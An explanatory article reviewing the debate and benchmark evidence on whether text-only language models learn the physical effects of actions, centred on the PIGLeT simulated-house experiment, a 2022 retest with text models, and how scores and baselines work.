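# Do text-only language models learn the physical consequences of events? The benchmark evidence

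## The question, the two expectations and how answers are scored

Event reasoning means working out what an event does to the objects involved. In artificial intelligence, it is usually tested on language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to predict next or missing words. Researchers give the model a short description, such as a robot throwing a mug to the floor, and ask what has happened to the mug. They disagree about whether a model that has learned only from text can answer such questions reliably, or whether it must first learn by acting in the world or in a simulation.

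The mug is a useful example because the verb establishes little more than that the mug has left the robot's hand. To tell whether a mug that fell on the floor is now broken, a reader needs more. *EVENTS REALM* (Spiliopoulou, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2022) lists the material of the mug, the fragility of ceramics, the hardness of the floor, and some way of combining these facts. The height of the fall and whether the mug was already broken could also matter. The sentence gives none of this information. A steel mug would survive the same throw, and a ceramic one might survive it on a thick rug.

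Some terms need fixing. An *event* is a happening that may alter objects, here nearly always an action by a person or a robot. An *attribute* is a property that takes one of a set of values; temperature, for instance, may be cold, room temperature or hot. A *state change* is a difference in some attribute before and after the event. The list of an object's attribute values before the action is its *pre-state*, and the list afterwards is its *post-state*. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *PIGLeT*, who worked with a simulated house, write a single step in that house as

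{o₁, …, o_N} × a → {o′₁, …, o′_N}

where each o is an object, given as its attribute values, a is the action, and the primes mark the same objects afterwards. One recorded triple of pre-state, action and post-state is a *transition*. In the mug's transition the location changes and the value of "broken" may flip from false to true, while the temperature stays put. So does nearly everything else in the room, and the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged is an old one in AI, the *frame problem*. Early programs met it with hand-written rules, which took a great deal of labour and did not generalise.

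### Four training conditions

Text against experience is the usual way of framing the dispute, but that contrast runs together four ways of training a model:

- (a) **Text pre-training only.** The model has learned to predict words in a large body of text. It answers questions about mugs with no further training.
- (b) **Text pre-training plus labelled outcomes.** Researchers take the same model and train it further on descriptions paired with the correct state changes.
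- (c) **Logged transitions.** The model trains on records from a simulator. Something else chose the actions.
- (d) **Own actions.** An agent acts in a physical or simulated world, observes the results, and chooses its next action in the light of them.

Embodied interaction, as this literature loosely uses the term, covers both (c), its weaker form, and (d), its stronger form. Zellers and colleagues motivate their 2021 experiment with the stronger form, noting that children learn about objects by handling them and that psychologists in a 1963 study failed to get kittens to learn passively. But the model in the experiment did learn passively. A scripted program, which they call an oracle, picked tasks at random in a simulated house and carried them out, and the model trained on the resulting log. A small model with this training beat a text model about a hundred times its size, which is evidence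 that detailed outcome records help. The experiment didn't test whether choosing one's own actions helps.

The line between (a) and (b) is similarly unclear. Strictly, a text-only model is one whose training data contain no images, video, sensor readings or simulator records. If researchers fine-tune such a model on sentences labelled by a simulator, only its pre-training meets this definition. A good score then shows that text pre-training plus a modest number of labelled outcomes is enough for the task, which is a weaker claim than that text alone is enough.

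Condition (a) has also become hard to test on the best systems. Most leading public models now train on images as well as text, so researchers cannot attribute a correct answer from one of them to text alone. Clean tests of (a) have to use older models or models deliberately trained only on text.

### The case for doubt

The doubt has its philosophical origin in Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which considers programs that manipulate symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes. Harnad argues that such a program is in the position of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each unfamiliar sign would lead only to other unfamiliar signs, so he thinks the learner could never find out what any of them stood for. He thinks the task would be difficult but possible for someone who already has a first language, since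 people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar.

The dictionary example is Harnad's own, and he discussed it alongside John Searle's older Chinese Room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. As Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Harnad was more hopeful than Searle. As a remedy, he proposed that elementary words get their meaning from sensory experience, through learned detectors for the features that mark out a category. Other words could then get their meaning from descriptions built out of the elementary ones. For example, a learner who has seen cups and handles can learn "mug" from a definition. So even on Harnad's account, text can teach a good deal once some words are grounded in experience.

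Harnad's argument applies less clearly to today's language models than its frequent citation suggests. He aimed it at rule-based symbolic AI and held that neural networks, which include language models, are not symbol systems. His point about input still applies, because a network that receives only text also has only signs to work from. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still treats text as being as ungrounded as any other symbol.

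Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, developed the modern version of this argument for language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions (E) and the communicative intents (I) that speakers use them to evoke. They argue that a model has no signal from which to learn M because its training data contains expressions but no intents, and that more text does not help because it adds only expressions.

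Their illustration applies directly to the mug. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk but fails when the conversation turns to what objects do. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus, which has never encountered a coconut or a rope, can only send back stock praise. When a bear later attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, the octopus cannot help.

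Two features of this argument limit what it predicts about benchmarks. First, it defines meaning in terms of communicative intent, which a model need not grasp to predict that the value of "broken" will flip to true. A model could in principle get every mug right and still lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. They do expect a system trained only on form to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because people keep producing new situations and the octopus would have to memorise endlessly many replies. That step is open to challenge, because a learner that extracts general patterns need not memorise replies one by one, and whether text contains general enough patterns is an empirical question. Second, Bender and Koller exclude models that researchers train further on labelled tasks, since the labels add information beyond form, so success under condition (b) would not refute them.

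Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) take a milder position in *Experience Grounds Language*. They hold that successful communication relies on a shared experience of the world, so work on text-only models requires parallel research on the physical and social setting of language. They offer no proof that text must fail. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that some researchers still trace models' weakness in basic cognitive skills to learning "passively from text alone", without feedback from experience. Their survey also classifies the prediction of physical dynamics as "embodied reasoning", which it defines as reasoning that depends on physical interaction with an environment. Taken literally, that definition answers the mug question without any experiment.

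A more practical reason for doubt is that people leave much of what happens out of their writing. *Reporting bias* is the gap between how often things happen and how often text mentions them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it in roughly a trillion words of web text, where "murdered" occurs about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. Plane crashes get more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States in 2006 a motorcycle crashed about once every 122,000 miles and a plane about once every 80 million. Text also omits obvious consequences. People rarely write that they paid for a book and then owned it. They also rarely write about what stays the same, so the frame problem is also a gap in the training data. Gordon and Van Durme give the example that solid objects tend to keep their shape and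 colour over time, a fact that hardly ever gets written down because people either have it from birth or learn it by physical interaction before they can speak.

Adding pictures does not automatically close the gap. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions that several open models use to learn to connect images with words. Someone captioning a photograph of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will fall, because it is too obvious. They estimate that about 0.2% of the captions in one collection of some two billion really express that one thing happens before or after another. In their tests, larger models and larger collections did not make up for this, but captions written by people instructed to include the missing information did help.

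### The case for expecting success

Reporting bias distorts how often text mentions events, but it does not remove them from text entirely. Predicting what happens to a dropped glass requires information about what tends to follow a fall, not how often glasses fall, and text contains indirect clues to this. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", where the "but" makes sense only if dropped glasses normally break. Text also reveals background assumptions. For example, someone who complains that both legs hurt implies that people have two.

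The same paper notes that people do write down outcomes that were in doubt. A driver who reports a crash will often add that the car was a total loss, because not every crash totals a car. If so, text should teach a model more about whether a thrown mug breaks than about the obvious fact that it ends up somewhere else. Instructions are another source of information about consequences. Recipes and how-to articles describe actions on objects in order, and a step such as "let the pan cool" implies that an earlier step heated it.

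Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, review earlier work on this question and are cautiously optimistic. Older models did badly on facts that are easy to see but seldom written down, such as the usual colour of bananas. Later studies found that text-trained models still learn a substantial amount of perceptual information. Ivanova and colleagues therefore expected models to do better than chance on physical questions, such as whether a dropped object is moving towards the ground or away from it, though perhaps worse than on social ones. They also warn that language models have often "solved" reasoning tests by exploiting accidental regularities in the wording. A high score on any such test therefore means little until someone has checked how well a model could do using those regularities alone.

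Ma and Narayanan take a position between these two in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (January 2026). They separate grounding from embodiment, which the older debate tended to treat as one. They define *grounding* as a consistent, causal connection between symbols and things outside the symbols, and *embodiment* as spatial presence in the physical world. They define intelligence by four properties (motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience) and argue that a software agent acting in a digital environment could have all four without a body. They say that prediction does not even need grounding, and cite the fluency of language models as proof. In their view, understanding causality requires both grounding and interaction, because a program that only manipulates symbols can continue patterns it has met but cannot generalise beyond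 its training.

Ma and Narayanan's argument helps the text-only side less in the case of the mug than their paper's title suggests. They leave open whether text by itself can ground meaning, since their conclusion does not depend on it. They maintain that a system could learn physical intuition without a body, from images and sound for instance, but concede that a body makes the learning far more efficient and "may be the only tractable way". Their reply to the objection is mostly that intelligence can do without physical intuition, which does not settle whether a text-only model can predict what happens to the mug. Their paper does supply the testable claim that a text-only model, if it merely continues familiar patterns, should do well on the actions and objects in its training examples and badly on new ones.

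### How researchers put the question

*Pre-training* is the first, general stage, in which the model repeatedly predicts hidden or upcoming words in a large body of text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's numerical weights after each error. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the weights further using labelled examples of one task, such as a few hundred or a few thousand descriptions with the correct state changes attached. *Prompting* does not change the weights. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the question, while a *few-shot* prompt puts a handful of worked examples before it.

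Spiliopoulou and colleagues found large differences between question formats. In some runs they asked about one attribute at a time ("Is the temperature of the mug different?"), and in others they listed all the attributes and had the model name those that had changed. A low score may therefore reflect a poorly worded question as much as missing knowledge, especially in condition (a), where the model gets no training in how to answer the question.

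### How researchers score the answers

*Exact match* counts a prediction as right only if every part of it is right. Zellers and colleagues use it as their main score, so a model must correctly predict all 42 attributes that their simulator gives an object. If a model predicts each attribute with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets the whole object right about 66% of the time (0.99⁴²). To reach 90% on whole objects, it would need about 99.75% accuracy on each attribute. Real errors are seldom independent. At the same 99% average, exact match could be as high as 99% if all the errors fall on the same 1% of objects, or as low as 58% if no object has more than one error.

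*F1* gives credit for partial success. Precision is the share of predicted changes that happened, recall is the share of actual changes that the model predicted, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a throw changes three of the mug's 42 attributes: its distance from the robot, whether the robot is holding it, and whether it is broken. Four possible answers would score as follows.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match | Attributes right |
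|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0 by convention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92.9% |
| Two of the three changes, no others | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 | 97.6% |
| All three changes and one false one | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Exactly the three changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

*Micro-F1* pools the counts over all objects and attributes before taking the mean, so common changes dominate. For example, if a test has 100 real changes, 90 in location and 10 breakages, a model that catches every location change, misses every breakage and raises no false alarms scores about 0.95. A reader interested in breakage needs the separate score for that attribute.

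Spiliopoulou and colleagues ask only *whether* an attribute changed, while Zellers and colleagues ask for its new value, so a model has to predict that the pan is hot, not just that its temperature changed. Because the tasks differ, the F1 of 94 in the first study can't be compared directly with the exact match of 81% in the second.

Both kinds of score need a baseline for comparison. The *no-change baseline* predicts that every object stays exactly as it was. Because most actions leave most attributes unchanged, it can score well. In the simulated-house data, it is right 94.8% of the time on whether an object is broken, so a model that scores 95% on that attribute may have learned nothing about breaking. On whole objects, the baseline is right 25.5% of the time, partly because the test deliberately includes some objects that do not change. Its F1 score is zero, which is the main reason for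 counting only changes.

The *n-gram baseline* measures how well state changes can be predicted without pre-training. It is a simple classifier that receives only the short word sequences in the description, such as "throws" or "throws the mug", and learns from the labelled examples how strongly each sequence is associated with each state change. If a test contains few kinds of action, and heating nearly always changes temperature while throwing nearly always changes location, the classifier can predict much of the answer from the verb. A pre-trained model has to beat this classifier before its score is evidence that pre-training helped. The margin may come from knowledge gained in pre-training. For instance, the model may know that vases are fragile even when no labelled example features a vase. In the 2022 retest, the margin was about six points of F1.

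## The 2021 experiment: learning from a simulated house

Zellers and colleagues compared a model trained on logged transitions, condition (c), with text models given only a few hundred labelled outcomes, condition (b). They built a dataset, PIGPeN, and a model, PIGLeT, which first learns what actions do from a simulator's records and then learns to connect that knowledge with English. PIGLeT predicted all of an object's attributes correctly 81.1% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the best text model, the much larger T5-11B.

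### The simulator and its records

PIGPeN's transitions come from THOR, an Allen Institute for AI (AI2) simulator of furnished rooms. In these rooms, a simulated robot can open, slice, heat, empty, pick up and throw household objects, and the program keeps an exact list of each object's attributes.

Much of what happens in THOR follows simple rules. According to *Material Properties*, a page of AI2's documentation for the simulator, temperature has only three values, and anything on a lit stove burner automatically becomes hot. Heat sources also cook raw food without a separate cooking action, and AI2 notes that only resetting the scene reverses cooking or breaking. AI2's *Actionable Properties* describes a force threshold that differs between objects because some are more fragile than others, so whether a thrown mug breaks depends on a number someone chose for mugs. A model trained on these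 records learns THOR's rules, which only roughly match real physics.

A scripted program acting in these rooms produced 280,000 transitions for training. Each record covers two objects with 42 attributes apiece. Usually the action targets one object and the other is a distractor. For about 2,000 more transitions, Zellers and colleagues paid crowd workers to describe the situation and the action in English. They used 500 of these descriptions for training, 500 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,000 for the final test. They also kept 30 object types out of the training descriptions to test whether a model could handle sentences about objects those descriptions didn't cover.

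Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning the Effects of Physical Actions in a Multi-modal Environment*, print one PIGPeN transition in full. The robot is holding a ceramic cup of liquid that weighs one to two pounds, and a faucet is three to four feet away. When the robot empties the cup, the only entry that changes in the two lists is the cup's, from filled to not filled. To score on exact match, a model has to make that change and reproduce everything else, including the distance to the faucet.

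This question is easier than the one about the mug on the floor, because PIGPeN's pre-state lists an object's material and whether it can break. A model still has to work out what follows from these facts, but it doesn't need to know them beforehand.

### How PIGLeT processes a transition

Choi, in *Grounded Causal Commonsense Reasoning*, a set of slides by one of the paper's co-authors, follows a robot heating a pan with an egg in it. The egg's pre-state includes the values "room temperature", "not cooked" and "broken". An *object encoder* turns the egg's attribute list into a vector, meaning a fixed-length row of numbers, and does the same for the pan. An *action encoder* turns the symbolic action ⟨heat up, pan⟩ into another vector. A small network called *Action Apply* combines the three vectors into new ones for the egg and the pan, and an *object decoder* converts each of these back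 into a full list of attribute values. With o₁ for the egg, o₂ for the pan and a for the action:

h₁ = Enc(o₁), h₂ = Enc(o₂), hₐ = Act(a)

(h₁′, h₂′) = Apply(h₁, h₂, hₐ)

ô₁′ = Dec(h₁′), ô₂′ = Dec(h₂′)

The hats mark predictions. If all goes well, the predicted egg is hot, cooked and still broken.

Training compares each predicted attribute with the recorded one. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the recorded value. If the recorded value is "hot", a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The model is also trained to turn an object's list of attributes into a vector and back again with no action in between, which should help it preserve the attributes that an action doesn't change.

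The example also shows why Action Apply needs both objects. The action names only the pan, but the egg changes too. A network given the egg without the pan would have less information for predicting that change.

Up to this point the model has seen no English. Zellers and colleagues separately trained a language model, similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, on books and Wikipedia. They then used the 500 described transitions to train it to turn a sentence such as "The robot heats up the pan" into a vector that could replace hₐ. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. The sentence only has to convey which action took place and what it acted on, because the dynamics model has already learned what heating does. The dynamics model is very small, with 11.9 million parameters (numerical weights) by Dagan and colleagues' count.

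PIGLeT can also state its prediction in English, for example that the pan becomes hot and the egg gets cooked. Human judges rated its summaries more accurate than those of the competing language models.

### The scores

The main competitor was T5, a Google model that reads and writes only text. Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of T5 on the same 500 descriptions. They wrote each object's attributes as a string in the style of JSON, a common data format that pairs names with values. T5 read the pre-state strings along with the English and had to write the post-state strings.

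The table gives exact-match scores on the test set, in percent. "Familiar" objects belong to types that appear in the 500 training descriptions, and "withheld" objects belong to the 30 types that do not.

| Model | All objects | Familiar | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGLeT | 81.1 | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| T5-11B | 64.2 | 79.5 | 59.1 |
| T5-Base | 53.9 | 69.2 | 48.8 |
| No-change baseline | 25.5 | 29.9 | 24.0 |

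T5-Base, with 220 million parameters, is much closer in size to PIGLeT than T5-11B. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model in the comparison at 175 billion parameters, scored 22.4% with a few worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. That is below the no-change baseline, so GPT-3 would have scored higher by copying its input. The low score probably reflects the format more than GPT-3's knowledge of household objects such as pans and mugs.

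Zellers and colleagues also tested variants of PIGLeT. Without the training on simulator records, the same design scored 10.4% on the validation set, again worse than copying. Letting the network consider both objects together, instead of one at a time, added about six points. When the model was given the symbolic action instead of the English sentence, it scored 89.3% on the same set. They treat this as an upper bound, since a language model that understood every sentence could do no better. So somewhat more than half of PIGLeT's errors come from the dynamics model, and the rest come from reading the English.

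Dagan and colleagues rebuilt PIGLeT and broke its scores down by action, which suggests where the dynamics model goes wrong. Their version was right on every object when the robot heated a pan and on 99.3% when it emptied a container, but on only 75.4% for slicing and 58.4% for putting one thing in or on another. The least accurate attributes were distance and size, at about 95%. THOR's records sort each of these into eight bands, so many of the exact-match failures probably come from choosing the wrong band for an object's size or distance. It is fair to count these errors, but they have little to do with whether a model has learned that heat cooks eggs.

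### The authors' reading

On their project page, Zellers and colleagues attribute the weak results of T5 and GPT-3 to their training. Both models learned only from internet text, "so they struggle to adapt to grounded situations in our finetuning setup". Choi makes a broader claim in her slides, crediting learning through interaction with "higher performance with 100x smaller models".

The paper's main evidence is the scores on withheld objects. PIGLeT's score is 3.6 points lower on withheld objects than on familiar ones, while T5-11B's is 20.4 points lower. (The paper's text gives T5's score as 77% and its drop as 18 points, but these figures belong to the 3-billion-parameter version.) On this reading, PIGLeT has learned how mugs behave and only needs to recognise which object a sentence is about, while T5 has to learn a mapping from sentences to outcomes that doesn't carry over well to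 new objects.

Choi illustrates this with a robot that empties a mug near a full sink. PIGLeT predicts that the mug will be empty and the sink full, while T5 predicts that both will be empty. Choi says T5 has learned "through text" that emptying one object empties everything in the room. Text seems unlikely to have taught it that. It seems more likely that T5 overgeneralised from its 500 training examples, few of which can have involved emptying anything.

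The second piece of evidence is that keeping the dynamics model separate helped. Zellers and colleagues adapted two earlier designs in which one language model, similar to Google's BERT, processes the sentence and the objects together. These scored 53.9% and 35.3% with components trained on the simulator's transitions, and 6.8% and 11.3% without that training. Training on the transitions therefore helped every design, and helped PIGLeT's the most.

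To test how much PIGLeT relied on its language model's training text, Zellers and colleagues also trained a version on books and Wikipedia after removing text that mentioned the withheld objects, so the word "mug" never appeared in it. They included the filtered text in their code release. This version still beat T5-11B overall, but it did worse than the ordinary PIGLeT on some withheld objects, such as sinks and microwaves.

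The set-up makes this striking result less surprising. The model always receives the attribute lists of both objects, and the mug's list includes its name as a symbol that appeared in the dynamics model's simulator training. If a sentence says the robot empties something, using an unfamiliar word for the object, and the two objects on offer are a full mug and a table, the model can guess what the word refers to. The loss on sinks and microwaves also counts against the paper's main conclusion, since it means that training on ordinary text contributed something the simulator had not.

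### Unequal data

A simpler explanation for PIGLeT's lead is that it trained on more directly relevant data. Both models trained on the same 500 examples of the task, but PIGLeT also trained on 280,000 transitions from the simulator that supplied the test. The experiment can't separate the effect of this additional data from the effect of a different kind of experience.

PIGLeT could learn THOR's conventions from hundreds of thousands of records, while T5 had to infer them from a few hundred and learn the answer format at the same time. These conventions include which of eight size bands a lettuce falls into after slicing, and how far an object is from the robot once the robot has picked it up. T5 was pre-trained on far more text than PIGLeT, but no web page lists these details.

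PIGLeT's lead over T5-11B comes almost entirely from the withheld objects. It leads by 21.1 points on those and by only 4.3 on familiar ones. The averages in the table imply that about three quarters of the test objects belong to withheld types, so these account for about 16 of the 17 points between the models overall. The withheld types were missing from the 500 descriptions but not from PIGLeT's simulator training, which included many examples of mugs being thrown and filled before the model was given a sentence about one.

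Zellers and colleagues did this deliberately, to test whether knowledge from a simulator would transfer to language without a paired example for each object, and it did. But the result provides little evidence about how the model would handle objects it has never encountered in any form.

Dagan and colleagues tested that case. They removed 14 object types, such as watches, pens and towels, from all the training data, including the simulator's transitions. They also removed 27 combinations of action and object, such as opening a toilet. Their rebuilt PIGLeT scored 85.0% overall and 39.0% on the cases they had removed. Zellers and colleagues had reported 80.2% for withheld objects. Dagan and colleagues conclude that the original test "was not a true zero-shot dataset".

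The drop to 39.0% is too large to ignore, but the figure rests on roughly 40 transitions, because the removed cases make up only about a tenth of a test set of 398. Dagan and colleagues also chose objects and combinations that were already rare. They used a different language model, more descriptions for fine-tuning (750) and a filtered set of transitions without any throwing, because they were preparing the data for a version with images. Nobody ran T5 on the same cases, so its 59.1% on the original withheld objects is not a fair comparison.

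Part of the reason is probably how the dynamics model represents objects. Dagan and colleagues point out that the simulator's symbols for a cup and a mug are unrelated codes. Learning what happens to a cup helps the model predict what happens to a mug only through the attributes they share. A language model has been trained on thousands of sentences that use the two words in similar ways. Text may therefore be the better source of a first guess about an object that is missing from the simulator records. The 2021 experiment could not detect this advantage because PIGLeT's training covered every object type.

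PIGLeT's 10.4% without simulator training shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce the gain, but it doesn't answer the objection. Comparing 280,000 transitions with none again changes the amount of relevant data as well as its kind. The comparison with the two BERT-style designs doesn't answer the objection either, because every network in it had the simulator's records. It shows only that some networks use those records better than others.

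The experiment lacks a test in which T5 also trains on the 280,000 transitions, written out as strings, before it sees the 500 descriptions. T5 would no longer be text-only, but the test would show whether the original gap came from the model or its training data. If T5 caught up with PIGLeT, the data would explain the gap, and a general text model could learn from it just as well. If T5 still lagged on the withheld objects, the case for a separate dynamics model would be much stronger. It would also be useful to train PIGLeT on 500, then 5,000, then 50,000 transitions to find out how many it needs to overtake T5.

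### The answer format

A related criticism is that the string format put the text models at a disadvantage. To get credit, T5 has to write 84 name-value pairs correctly, 42 for each of two objects, though it had no earlier exposure to this format for objects such as mugs and sinks. PIGLeT's decoder has the list of attributes built in and was trained to fill it in on every simulator record. Spiliopoulou and colleagues later rescored text models on this dataset using a different question and metric, and they argue that the original set-up understated what such models can do.

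T5-11B got 79.5% of the familiar objects completely right, which weakens this complaint, because it shows that 500 examples were enough for the model to learn to write the strings. Format could still account for some of the loss on withheld objects, if the model found it harder to write out a list for a type of object whose list it had never had to write. Format is a much better explanation for GPT-3's results, because GPT-3 had no fine-tuning and had to learn the whole scheme from the few long examples that fit in a prompt.

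### Logged or chosen actions

PIGLeT learned from a scripted program's log, which is condition (c), although Zellers and colleagues describe it as learning "through interaction". Their code stores the program's action sequences as files before training starts, so PIGLeT's mistakes don't affect what it sees next.

Unlike most text and video, the log names every action and lists the full state before and after it. Because the scripted program also chose its tasks at random, the data are closer to a long series of small experiments than to ordinary observation, and a model can learn from them what an action causes as well as what tends to accompany it. This may be most of what a learner needs in a world with so few kinds of action. An agent that chose its own actions might do better if it tried combinations it was unsure about, such as throwing each kind of cup to see which ones break, or worse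 if it kept repeating what it already knew. Testing this would require comparing an agent that gathers its own 280,000 transitions with a copy of PIGLeT trained on the scripted ones.

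## The 2022 retest: text-only models and a word-count baseline

Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested text models on an easier task set in the same simulated house, and PIGLeT's lead almost disappeared. PIGLeT, trained on 280,000 simulator transitions, reached a micro-F1 of 94.4. After fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled descriptions, T5-Base reached 94.1 and RoBERTa-base, another model trained only on text, reached 93.9. An n-gram baseline with no pre-training reached 87.9. Text models can therefore learn this task without simulator transitions, but a program that only checks which words occur can learn most of it too.

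### The new question

In the 2021 task, a model received each object's full list of attribute values and had to write out the updated list after the action. In the retest, the model instead receives a crowd worker's description of the scene and the action, and must identify which of 14 attributes changed for a named object. It doesn't have to give the new value, so a model that marks a heated pan's temperature as changed gets full credit even if it would have predicted that the pan became cold.

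Models need the pre-state, the list of attribute values before the action, to do well on the original task. When Dagan and colleagues withheld it from their rebuilt PIGLeT, exact match on the full dataset fell from 86.4% to 29.2%. Most attributes stay the same, so the pre-state contains most of the answer. Without it, a model has to guess values such as a mug's size and distance. Asking only what changes avoids this problem.

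The text models get the relevant facts, such as whether the mug is full or what it is made of, from what the crowd workers wrote. Zellers and colleagues showed each worker the scene before and after the action, along with the attributes of the two objects, and asked for enough detail that a reader could infer what happens next. A worker who saw that a mug was full before the action and empty afterward had good reason to mention the water.

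The descriptions therefore tend to include the relevant details of the state before the action, chosen by someone who knew the outcome. Ordinary prose seldom includes details selected this way. These details may also give the answer away, since a description that mentions water in a mug probably comes before an action that involves the water. Nobody has measured how much this helps the models.

### Four ways to ask about the mug

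Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate their question formats with a robot that throws a mug to the ground. The mug's location, shape and composition change, presumably because it breaks, but its temperature does not.

| Format | What the model receives after the description | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-prompt | A general question about what happens next to the mug, with no attributes named | A row of ones and zeros, one for each attribute |
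| Single-attribute | A separate question for each attribute, such as "Is the location of the mug different?" | A separate statement for each attribute |
| All-attribute | One request to consider location, temperature, shape and composition | One sentence naming location, shape and composition |
| k-attribute | One request about location and shape, and another about temperature and composition | One sentence naming location and shape, and another naming composition |

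The zero-prompt format is so named because the question doesn't mention any attributes. It is not zero-shot testing, since the model is still fine-tuned. During fine-tuning, the model must learn that the first position in its output stands for location, the second for temperature, and so on. Because the output has a fixed length, the model can't answer questions about attributes outside the original list.

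Single-attribute questions remove that restriction, since anyone can put a new word into the question. They also focus the model on the part of the description relevant to one attribute. However, asking about each attribute separately prevents the model from learning that some changes occur together. A mug that breaks usually changes shape too, but a model that answers the two questions separately can give inconsistent answers. The format is also slow, because each object requires 14 passes through the model, one for each attribute.

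The all-attribute format covers all the attributes in one pass and lets the model use such connections. But the list of attributes never varies during training, so the model can learn to ignore it. The k-attribute format is meant to prevent this by randomly splitting the attributes for each training example into one to five groups, with one question per group. The model then has to read the list, because the right answer depends on which attributes are in it.

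The results for the simulated house include only two of these formats, zero-prompt with RoBERTa and all-attribute with T5. The other two matter mainly for attributes that a model has never had to predict, which Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested on how-to articles. On the household data, RoBERTa with no attributes named did about as well as T5 with all of them named. Careful wording of the question can't have mattered much there, unless RoBERTa's other strengths made up for a worse format.

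### The scores

The first three rows pool all 14 attributes. The rest give F1 for the five attributes that the paper singles out as challenging.

| Score | PIGLeT | T5-Base, all-attribute | RoBERTa-base, zero-prompt | n-gram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 97.4 | 93.0 | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| Recall | 91.6 | 95.4 | 92.6 | 88.0 |
| F1 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 87.9 |
| Distance | 93.6 | 91.7 | 90.6 | 78.8 |
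| Size | 79.2 | 83.5 | 82.7 | 74.7 |
| Mass | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Temperature | 99.6 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 94.0 |
| Broken | 92.8 | 90.3 | 94.7 | 79.4 |

PIGLeT's lead of 0.3 to 0.5 points is too small to rank the top three models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues report one figure per model and don't measure how much it varies between training runs. Dagan and colleagues trained their rebuilt PIGLeT ten times on the full dataset, and its exact match score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Exact match is a different score, but this variation suggests that a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily come from chance.

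For every 1,000 real changes, T5 misses 46 and PIGLeT misses 84, but T5 also predicts about 72 changes that don't happen, compared with about 24 for PIGLeT. Which model is better depends on the use. T5 would probably be better for a robot that has to avoid breaking things, because a false alarm would do less harm than a missed change.

PIGLeT's clearest advantage is on temperature, where it scores 99.6 and the text models score 95 to 96, barely above the n-gram baseline. The likely reason is that PIGLeT still receives the pre-state. Turning on the stove under a pan that is already hot doesn't change the pan's temperature, but a model that reads only the description can't know this if the worker didn't mention that the pan was hot. If so, the gap comes from information missing from the descriptions, not from the text models knowing too little about stoves.

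On size, by contrast, both text models score about four points higher than PIGLeT. The scoring may explain part of this gap. PIGLeT predicts which of eight size bands an object will fall into, so if it picks the wrong band for an object that didn't change, it has in effect predicted a change. The text models don't have to choose a band. Spiliopoulou and colleagues don't explain how they converted PIGLeT's predicted values into changes, but the obvious way is to compare them with the pre-state.

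The same conversion would also hide some of PIGLeT's errors. If a lettuce shrinks from a large size band to a small one and PIGLeT predicts a medium one, the predicted size is wrong, but PIGLeT would still be credited with getting the change right. Overall, the comparison probably favours the text models a little, because they trained on the exact task being tested, while PIGLeT trained on a more detailed one.

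### How counting words gets to 88

The n-gram baseline is a logistic regression, which is about the simplest classifier in common use. It has one weight for each short word sequence and each attribute. To predict whether an attribute changes, it adds up the weights of the sequences that occur in the text and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

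Each x is 1 if its sequence occurs and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the weight of that sequence, and b is a starting value that reflects how rare the change is. In an invented example, the classifier for "broken" has a starting value of −4 and weights of +3 for "throws", −1 for "picks up", +1.5 for "ceramic", −1.5 for "steel" and +0.5 for "mug".

| Text | Total (z) | Probability that the mug breaks |
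|---|---|---|
| The robot throws the ceramic mug | 1.0 | 73% |
| The robot throws the steel mug | −2.0 | 12% |
| The robot picks up the ceramic mug | −3.0 | 5% |

These answers are sensible, but producing them requires no concept of a mug. The weights come entirely from the labelled examples. A common training method starts every weight at zero and goes through the examples one at a time. For each example, it adds a small multiple of (y − p) to the weight of every sequence that occurs, where y is 1 if the object broke and 0 if it didn't. When a thrown ceramic mug breaks, the weights of "throws", "ceramic" and "mug" all go up. When the robot picks up a mug and it doesn't break, the weight of "mug" goes down. After many examples, "throws" has a large positive weight and "mug" has a small one.

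This method works well in the simulated house because the action largely determines the result. Spiliopoulou and colleagues count only eight kinds of event in the data. Dagan and colleagues note that turning an appliance on always has the same effect in these records, so a model can predict the result from the name of the action and the object.

When Dagan and colleagues removed all the throws from the data, a model that saw only the action and the names of the objects predicted whether an object was broken with 99.86% accuracy in each of ten runs. This suggests that almost nothing in the full dataset breaks unless it is thrown, so the only difficulty left is to predict which thrown objects survive.

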